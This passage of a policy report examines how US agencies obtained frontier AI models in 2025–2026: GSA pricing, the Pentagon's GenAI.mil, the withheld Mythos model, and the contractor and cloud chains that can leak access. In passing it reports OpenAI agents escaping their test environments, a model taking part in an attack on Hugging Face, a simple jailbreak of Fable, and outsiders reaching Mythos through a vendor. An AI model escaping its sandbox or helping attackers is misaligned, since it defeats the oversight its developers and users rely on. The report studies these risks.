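The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, made the models almost free for agencies. In August 2025 it offered them ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within a week it had a similar agreement for Anthropic's Claude, open to all three branches of government, and in September it added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency. At those prices an agency could give everyone an account without seriously discussing the cost.

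The Claude announcement promised Anthropic's frontier models, with continuous updates as new capabilities became available. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the $1 offer, repeated the promise but restricted the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet base models, Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized lines. So a government-wide contract can leave out a developer's strongest models even when the announcement promises frontier models.

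In autumn 2026 GSA switched to charging by use. Its agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on 1 October, gives a 50% discount for 27 months with no minimum order. An agreement with Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Both agreements are also open to state, local and tribal governments.

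The change in pricing affects how many people get accounts. When an agency pays for each user, managers have some reason to ask who needs an account. OpenAI has now waived its monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, so an idle account costs nothing. Heavy use can still be expensive. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester warned that a small group of power users can run up a disproportionate share of the bill. A tight budget would therefore limit queries, which makes distillation harder, but it would do little to limit the number of logins someone could steal.

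OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that its new agreement would extend access to about 23 million people across all levels of government. Anthropic said that about 500 government organisations use Claude, that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. Both companies reported these figures themselves, and Business Today noted that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's.

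Anthropic's figures are surprising, if they are even roughly right, because President Trump directed federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The agencies had until the end of September to finish (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). GSA still signed the new agreement in October, even though an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk the month before. Some of the growth may have come from state and local governments, and some may have happened before February. But the president's order does not seem to have ended civilian agencies' use of Claude.

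### The security authorisation

Before an agency can run a model, a senior official has to authorise the system it runs on. The official reviews how the system protects information, accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf, and signs an "authorisation to operate". M-25-21 leaves in place OMB's general rules for this, which are in Circular A-130. For cloud services, a shared programme called FedRAMP checks a product against common standards so that agencies don't each have to start from nothing. Claude for Government became generally available on 30 September 2026 at FedRAMP's High level, which permits sensitive unclassified work.

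The Pentagon adds its own scale of "impact levels". Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Approval for secret and top secret data is much harder to get, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* that such work needs a specialised cloud that is physically separate from other systems and that only the department can use.

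These checks mainly protect the government's data. A reviewer checks whether outsiders could read what officials type into the system, or whether the vendor could train on it. Developers withhold models for other reasons, such as the fear that a model will write a working attack program for anyone who asks. An authorising official can consider this risk, and a careful one would, but a certificate for handling sensitive files doesn't show that anyone did. M-25-21 has a separate process for accepting the risks of a particular use of AI. Agencies are asked to let trained officials decide at the "lowest appropriate level", so the person who approves a use may know little about how many other offices have approved something similar.

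Hegseth's strategy was meant to speed this up. He told the department to practise "reciprocity", in which one office accepts an authorisation that another has already granted, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That view may be defensible for a model that drafts procurement documents, but it is harder to defend when the developer is unsure it can control the model.

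### GenAI.mil

The best-documented rollout is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, approved at Impact Level 5. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced that AI had reached all desktops in the Pentagon and in American military installations worldwide. It also said that further models would be available to civilians, contractors and military personnel.

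The launch was abrupt. Staff saw a pop-up on their computers that read "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind it. Hegseth cleared up the confusion in a memo, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, saying he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and use it in their work immediately.

Officials have given several figures for how many people did. The 1.2 million in the table comes from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

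| When | Number | What the number counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department | DefenseScoop |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | "Unique users" of the site | Breaking Defense |
| About five months after launch | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 31 August 2026 | 1.7 million | "Users" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

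Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, but he was more likely loosely describing a total. Counts of "unique" or "discrete" users normally include everyone who has logged in at least once. If the 1.7 million at the end of August was such a total and Michael's statement was literally true, the daily users in June would have made up 88% of everyone who had logged in by the end of the summer. Few office products are used that regularly, and some employees are on leave on any given day. The number of people who use the site on an ordinary working day is not public.

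Sources also differ on the size of the workforce. Hegseth's strategy gives three million civilian and military personnel, Breaking Defense includes contractors' staff in the same three million, and Michael used 3.5 million. The 1.7 million users are 57% of the smaller figure and 49% of the larger, so it is unclear whether most of the department has used the site. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the platform as "used by 3 million" personnel, which counts everyone allowed to use it as a user.

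Growth also slowed. The site gained its first 1.1 million users in about two months, roughly 18,000 a day, and the next 600,000 in almost seven months, about 3,000 a day. Glassman doubted that use would ever reach 100%, since many employees are mechanics who don't sit at a computer. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) also cites a Brookings Institution finding that staff shortages, a risk-averse culture and procurement difficulties have slowed adoption across the government. However, the risk of stolen or lent accounts depends more on the total number of users than on daily use, because an outsider can use a login whose owner has forgotten about it.

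Users were soon building agents as well as asking questions. Glassman said that about two weeks after the department began offering tools for building agents, its staff had made 100,000 of them. Public accounts describe agents customised for certain tasks but don't give the number that can act on other systems, so most may be little more than saved instructions for drafting a particular form. Still, the total shows how fast staff take up what a platform offers. By June only 50,000 people had signed up for training, half the number of agents, and there was a waiting list.

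When asked about safeguards, Michael compared AI to a web browser. Employees could search for things the department doesn't want them to, but policies forbid it. Relying on policies is a reasonable way to supervise people who use a model that anyone can buy. If the department gave the same people a withheld model, it would need to know how they actually used it.

### Whether the mandates reach withheld models

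These mandates do not force a withheld model into general use. The Pentagon's 30-day target depends on public release, the GSA agreements cover commercial products, and the Action Plan is not binding. OMB dealt with Mythos separately, by email. The models on GenAI.mil are modified versions of public ones, according to Breaking Defense.

Even released products have reached the department slowly. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February 2026, and the department launched it on 31 August, 203 days later. Breaking Defense had reported that Grok joined the site before Christmas, but Lopez's article for the Pentagon's news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, gives it the same launch date as ChatGPT. These delays are counted from a product's announcement, so they don't directly measure performance against the 30-day target for new models. But they suggest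 that a vendor's agreement and a secretary's enthusiasm are not enough to get a model onto the platform quickly.

No executive order reported from the autumn of 2026 gives agency staff a right to any model. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* describes two orders that Trump signed on 29 September. One replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official language, and the other creates a website through which the public can reach federal services.

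On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include Michael, whose office built GenAI.mil, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force has 120 days to report on risks and on the government's role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so its report would be due in early February 2027. It could recommend either expanding or further limiting access to restricted models.

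The better argument for concern is that officials could make a withheld model widely available without a new mandate. The Pentagon already has accounts for 1.7 million people, a network that reaches its desktops, and contracts with several frontier developers. If a developer agreed to supply a withheld model at Impact Level 5, officials would have to authorise it and add it to a menu. Congress would not need to vote on this administrative decision, and the public might not hear about it. The same officials could use ordinary software to restrict the model to a small group, but they would have to choose to do so.

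Managers have an incentive to roll AI models out widely. Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future resource decisions mainly on those measurements. He also ordered a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he wanted the speed of deployment in the strategy's leading projects, including GenAI.mil, to become a benchmark for other programmes. A manager who limits a strong model to twenty specialists will look worse on a count of users than one who opens it to twenty thousand. Measuring mission impact could correct for this, but it is much harder than counting users. Glassman said that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains in efficiency.

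The strategy also concerns which version of a model the department gets. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are contractual rules, separate from a model's technical safeguards, so a vendor could accept "any lawful use" and still supply a model that refuses to write attack code. But a customer with the right to every lawful use will probably object to those refusals, since attack code for a military operation can be lawful.

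One of GSA's agreements already comes close to the boundary. OpenAI offers government staff GPT-6 Astra, the model it had slowed down over cyberattack fears, and FedScoop reported that agencies will also get some access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, at half price. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. It is not public how many officials will get those looser safeguards or who will choose them. The discount changes little if OpenAI approves each team separately, but if an agency can enrol whomever it likes, a version the public cannot use will spread through an ordinary purchasing agreement.

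The 30-day target depends on companies selling their best models to the public. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped doing so, as some of their employees were urging in November 2026, the target would no longer apply to the strongest models, and the department would be left with the ageing ones that Hegseth said it could not accept. Officials could then follow the strategy's wording and wait, or follow its purpose and ask for the withheld models directly.

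## Mythos in United States agencies in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Several agencies asked for the model that spring without waiting for a mandate. In the three months after the announcement, some agencies got it and others waited for instructions, and in June Anthropic switched off a newer version for every customer. This is the closest case on record to the department of three million, though it probably involved far fewer government users.

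### Project Glasswing and the OMB email

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the number of partners at about 50. According to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*, the company's leaders became worried when testers used the model to find critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers could uncover.

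Senior officials were recommending the model to banks before most agencies could use it. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. According to NDTV Profit's *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI*, Anthropic had already briefed staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.

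On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, sent an email titled "Mythos Model Access" to technology and cybersecurity chiefs at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others. He wrote that OMB was working with model providers, other companies and the intelligence community on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information in the coming weeks but gave no timeline and did not say that agencies would get the model.

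After Bloomberg reported the email, an OMB spokesperson played it down, saying that the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy process under way on the matter, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*. The email and the spokesperson's statement are just about compatible, since OMB could prepare safeguards without granting access. But a security chief at an agency such as the Justice Department could not have told from them whether to start preparing.

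Barbaccia called giving the model to agencies "releasing" it, as most people would, even though no member of the public would have got an account. More importantly, he had a modified version in mind. If OMB had given agencies a version that could find flaws but refused to write attacks, a careless or dishonest user could have done less harm. It is unclear whether anyone built such a version for agencies.

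According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, OMB sent the email because agencies kept asking whether they could use Mythos. The departments of Energy and the Treasury, which oversee the security of the electric grid and the financial system, could use the model to find vulnerabilities at companies and local governments. One administration official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models.

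Some officials suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's danger. One told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. David Sacks, a co-leader of the president's council of technology advisers, made a similar complaint but conceded that the warnings about the model's cyber capabilities had some truth. If the danger was smaller than Anthropic claimed, giving the model to agencies mattered less. However, the officials who asked for access evidently believed it could do something their existing tools could not.

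### Which agencies had the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, was one of the earliest known users of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the agency was using the model. CAISI was reportedly testing it.

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that more than 40 companies and organisations were using Mythos, but CISA, the country's main civilian cyber-defence agency, did not have access. This is odd, because Anthropic had briefed CISA and had restricted the model so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. CISA's own troubles may have played a part. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios said it was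 unclear whether the turmoil had slowed the agency.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June but still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that technology leaders at other agencies had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Eight weeks earlier, Barbaccia had promised more information "in the coming weeks".

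The table shows that agencies got access piecemeal. Most of the reports it is based on rely on anonymous sources, so it may leave out agencies that used the model without saying so publicly.

| Agency | Reported access | Time of report |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Used Mythos Preview; parts of the agency later lost Mythos 5 | April and June 2026 |
| CAISI | Reportedly tested Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
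| CISA | None at first, then full access to Mythos Preview | April and June 2026 |
| Treasury | Negotiated for access | April 2026 |
| Energy | Had an interest in the model, according to an administration official | April 2026 |
| Unnamed agencies | Received clearance for Mythos 5 along with private companies | June 2026 |

Officials also considered having CISA centrally scan other agencies' networks with Mythos, instead of giving each agency its own access. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) attributes this account to three people with knowledge of the discussions, one of them a White House official.

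A central team would greatly reduce the number of accounts to protect. A hundred agencies with thirty users each would have 3,000 accounts, while a central team of sixty could run the scans and send each agency the results for its own systems. But one office would then hold a list of the flaws in every agency's systems, which would be a very attractive target for theft. CISA would also need enough people to do the work, and it had just lost a third of its staff.

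CPO Magazine reported, citing an inside source, that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Mythos to scan government software, with a focus on the government's code repositories. The team already carried out security assessments and hacking exercises for other agencies. It had reportedly found a large number of vulnerabilities, though the sources did not say which agencies it had examined. If the report is right, one team's use of Mythos could benefit many agencies whose staff had no account.

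### What the Pentagon dispute changed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon determined some of this access, for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous Mythos was. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

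The courts treated the two designations differently, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order to the agencies, and in August permanently barred enforcement of that designation. The other designation stayed in force, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September. Civilian agencies were therefore free to negotiate for Mythos in April, while the Pentagon could not sign new contracts with Anthropic. The March ruling also helps explain why civilian use of Claude grew so much in a year when the president had ordered agencies to drop it.

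The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest tool, while the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The simplest explanation is that the NSA needed the model and somebody made an exception. A control that can be waived because a model is useful is a weak way to contain that model.

The designation would have been a poor safeguard in any case, because the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, not about how many people at an agency should have accounts or who would read the logs. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from eight other companies on its classified systems, so the dispute had more effect on which companies' models its staff used than on how powerful those models were.

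### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic replaced the preview with two products. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the government. Fable 5, the version with guardrails, went to the public.

Three days later, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models late that Friday. As a result, American agencies and companies also lost access to Mythos 5.

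The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak of Fable that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a piece of software and fix any flaws. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) relayed reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

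The order showed that a developer could withdraw a restricted model from the government and everyone else at short notice. Anthropic was able to do so within hours because its customers had only query access.

However, this was close to the easiest possible test, because Mythos 5 had been available for only three days and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. By contrast, when the president ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, he gave the Pentagon and others that already used it six months to phase it out.

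The shutdown left Anthropic's other models running, apparently including Mythos Preview, since DiMolfetta reported on 17 June that CISA now had it. If so, the government cut off the newer restricted model while agencies could keep using the older one, which Anthropic had also considered too dangerous for the public.

The NSA's position is harder to work out. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was published on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic had supposedly cut off everyone's access. Those parts of the NSA may have lost the model with everyone else, and the dispute with the Pentagon may have complicated its return. Or they may have kept it after 12 June under a separate arrangement, in which case the shutdown was less complete than Anthropic's statement suggests.

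On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Engadget cited a report by the news site Semafor that the clearance covered more than 100 institutions, including major corporations and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had determined "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners.

Fable stayed off until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, so the department allowed the more dangerous model back before the guarded one. That order makes more sense if officials trusted a list of known organisations more than Fable's guardrails.

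### Customer lists that the government approves

Until June, Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos. That changed over the summer, although no law gave the government the job.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which the government could vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. This vetting gives government testers access to a model but does not entitle an agency's ordinary staff to use it. The government had not finished developing the framework by late June, according to AsiaOne.

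Meanwhile, officials went further than the order. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 such customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing the customers company by company, without any law or oversight.

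The practice seemed to be spreading in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House described participation as voluntary, but a developer that had just lost two products for more than two weeks might find it hard to decline.

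There are good reasons to involve the state. An intelligence agency may know of a customer's links to a foreign government that the developer has no way of discovering. But the change also removed a check on the government's own use. In April, an agency that wanted Mythos needed the agreement of a company outside government, which could have refused. If the White House approves the list, an agency that wants a withheld model can ask another part of the same government, which has its own reasons to agree.

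The restrictions on Sol did not last long. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorisation. This was 39 days after the announcement of the list of 20 customers, and weeks after one of the models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agencies that waited for the product therefore did almost as well as those that had lobbied for a place on the list.

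### Restricted versions of Astra and Argon

By the autumn OpenAI and Google had programmes similar to Glasswing. In August OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained to find and test security holes, including one that is less likely to refuse risky tasks. Partners such as Accenture, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike use the models to protect their customers.

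Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that GPT-6 Astra went first to vetted Daybreak participants in September. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. Security teams apply for it through Daybreak. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that its users set. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that this was a response to the company's agents escaping from their test environments over the summer.

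Agencies could get these restricted functions through the GSA agreement that gives them some access to Daybreak, but by December 2026 none appears to have said publicly that it was using them. This is weak evidence that none was, because most of what is known about Mythos in government came from anonymous sources, and agencies seldom announce which hacking tools they have.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and also gave access to a small group first. Its Fairwind programme lets trusted cyber defenders use the model without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*, from Digital Trends, reported that Google was working with the American government to offer the government access, and planned to finish testing with agencies and partners before a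 wider release. Google did not say how many officials would take part, and the agencies involved do not appear to have identified themselves.

Fairwind's rules are narrower than the known terms of the June clearance for Mythos 5. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation and forbids partners to resell or share access. It also restricts access to approved teams within each organisation, so someone must at least ask who will use the model.

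### The five questions applied to Mythos

Users could do a great deal with Mythos because they got the version that Anthropic was withholding from the public. Most of the organisations with access used it to look for flaws in their own networks, according to Axios' sources. CISA had "full" access to Mythos Preview, so it probably did not get the modified version that Barbaccia had mentioned. The NSA has more use than most agencies for a tool that finds flaws in other people's systems, but nothing published shows what it did with the model.

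It is harder to judge whether anyone could see how agencies used the model. Anthropic kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but it has not said publicly whether the same rule applied to agencies using Mythos. The company had been supplying models for classified government networks since 2024. If the NSA used Mythos on such a network, Anthropic may have seen little or nothing of what the agency's analysts asked.

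The June shutdown showed that access to Mythos could be withdrawn, at least while the model was new. It is the strongest evidence that giving Mythos to agencies was not release in the way that publishing the weights would have been. Anthropic and the government were also able to restore access selectively two weeks later.

Users could still pass on access or findings. Outsiders had already reached Mythos through a vendor in April, despite the list of approved organisations. The June shutdown could not erase any list of flaws that a user had already saved.

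The limited public evidence about who could use the model counts against calling the rollout a release. Anthropic or the government chose every institution that got access. Access spread slowly, and CISA waited two months for a model that seemed well suited to its work. The only CISA team reported to have used the model was a group of specialists. The rollout looks much more like a series of small pilots than like GenAI.mil.

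But the published figures are for institutions, and release depends on how many people have access. If each of 100 cleared institutions had 20 users, 2,000 people would have access, few enough for a competent office to know who they all were. With 2,000 users each, the total would be 200,000, too many for Anthropic or the Commerce Department to have chosen individually. Reports of specialist teams make the smaller number more plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published a count. Spending records help little, since the Congressional Research Service found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, a State Department award of $18,960.

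## Access by contractors, cloud hosts and resellers

When an agency gets a withheld model, other companies usually supply the computers, sell the subscription, build tools around the model and employ some of the people who use it. Each company may give access to staff whom neither the developer nor the agency chose, and a count of approved agencies doesn't include those people.

### The path of a request

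Suppose an army logistics officer logs in to GenAI.mil and asks Gemini to compare two maintenance contracts. The Department of War says that the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in its research office, drove the platform's development, and that Google Cloud supplies the model as Gemini for Government.

The platform has to check who the officer is. It can then find relevant documents and attach them to the request (a method called retrieval-augmented generation), so the request may contain far more than the officer typed. The request goes to the computers that run Gemini, and the model writes an answer. The department also advertised that Gemini grounds its answers in Google Search. A search could reveal part of the officer's question to whoever runs the search service, and the launch statement gives no details of what text goes there or who keeps it. The answer comes back by the same route,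 and any computer on the way could keep a copy.

Google is both the developer and the cloud host here, so the chain of companies between the model and its users is about as short as it can be. More companies were involved in bringing Claude to classified networks. In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform, on AWS's computers. Palantir is the integrator, which means it connects the model to an agency's data and other software. An agency's request passes through Palantir's software to Claude on AWS's computers, and Anthropic's staff may never see it.

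A reseller such as Carahsoft handles orders and invoices and is normally not on the route between the agency and the model. But if it also manages the agency's accounts, its staff can create new ones.

Contractors who build tools on top of a model can also get access to it, which is easy to overlook. An agency might hire a contractor to write a program that uses the model to pick out safety problems in inspection reports. The program needs an API key, and the contractor's engineers usually hold it, at least while they are building. If the finished tool sends every user's requests with that one key, the host and the model's developer see a single customer and cannot tell the users apart. Users can be told apart only from the tool's own logs, and the contractor may be the one who decides whether to keep any.

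The table shows what staff at each link can normally do. A contract or a careful technical design can remove some of this access.

| Link in the chain | See requests? | Hold credentials? | Administer what? | Reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency platform (GenAI.mil) | Yes, through its logs | Yes, for every user | Accounts, limits, connected documents | No, if a cloud company runs the model |
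| Contractor who builds a tool | Those sent through the tool | The tool's key | The tool | No |
| Reseller (Carahsoft) | Normally not | Only if it manages accounts | Billing, sometimes accounts | No |
| Integrator (Palantir) | Yes, unless the design prevents it | The keys that connect its platform to the model | Its platform, including what agents may do | Normally not |
| Cloud host (Google Cloud, AWS) | Possibly, since its machines process them | Those for the machines | The machines | Yes, unless the system resists copying |
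| Developer (Google, Anthropic) | Yes on its own servers, perhaps never on a closed network | Those for its own service | Model versions and safeguards | Yes |

The last column is more worrying for Mythos than it looks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the report Anthropic published that month, notes that the public Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs in its broader blocking classifiers. Any host that stores Fable's weights therefore also stores Mythos's, and a thief who copied them would have Mythos. Because the two products differ only in configuration, the staff who can change the classifiers' settings matter as much as those who guard the weights.

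Seeing requests is also of limited use unless somebody compares them over time. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. According to ai.rud.is, the company said it had caught several attackers who were using stolen customer accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. An agency with secrets will often want a supplier that keeps no data. In September Anthropic offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. How well that works against an attack spread over a long period depends on how much information the monitor can keep about earlier requests.

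### Contractors as ordinary users

Contractors' staff also use the models for everyday work. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it promised further models to "all civilians, contractors, and military personnel". Contractors' employees often sit next to officials and do much the same job, and many hold clearances for the most sensitive work. Edward Snowden held such a clearance when he took documents from the NSA while working for a contractor.

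An account for a contractor's employee still differs from an official's in a few practical ways. The contractor hires, reassigns and dismisses the person, and the agency has to learn that they have been reassigned or dismissed before it can close the account. The same person may work for two agencies, or for an agency and a private client. The department's offer of free training, read literally, covers only its own employees, although that may just be loose wording.

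A company that works for the Pentagon may also compete with the developer, for example by building its own AI models. Its staff could learn a lot from using a withheld model every day, even if they followed every rule about copying its answers. A developer that withholds a model to keep its lead over rivals would want to know which contractors have accounts, but it can't choose among them if it has promised to serve "all contractors".

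### What contracts and nationality rules can control

An agency can use its contract to limit accounts to named people, forbid resale, require the contractor to report a breach within a fixed time, and reserve the right to inspect the contractor's logs. The prime contractor, which is the company that signs with the agency, can put the same terms into its agreements with subcontractors. Someone who breaks these terms may lose their job, and the company may lose the contract.

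All of this depends on somebody finding out, because a subcontractor cannot report a stolen key it does not know about, and an agency will not inspect a subcontractor's supplier it has never heard of. The agency also has less say over who is hired at each further layer. It picks a prime contractor, which picks a subcontractor, which hires its own staff. The agency can require a background check at every layer, but the quality of the check depends on who carries it out.

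Nationality rules are clearer and easier to enforce, at least for employees whose citizenship the employer has verified. They give a foreign government fewer opportunities to place its nationals near a model, but they don't protect against a citizen who is careless, angry or paid by a foreign government. The June 2026 bar on foreign nationals also showed that a rule that is easy to write can be very hard to apply to existing customers.

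They can also miss people who support a system from elsewhere. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands for them, so on paper nobody in China had access. Some escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

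### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

The best-known failure of this kind involved Anthropic's own suppliers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it also received screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group almost certainly had access.

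The forum was a Discord channel for people who gather information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly got in by using that contractor's access and guessing the model's location.

Part of the information behind the guess came from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, a software tool Mercor used. The LiteLLM compromise allegedly began with another supplier. If this account is right, a weakness several companies away from Anthropic helped unauthorized users find Claude Mythos.

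The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relayed the group's claim that it used Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Its members reportedly described their interest as curiosity. They may also have kept to harmless requests to reduce the chance that Anthropic would notice them, which was the explanation Tom's Hardware gave.

Anthropic confirmed much less at the time. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that it was not clear which vendor was involved.

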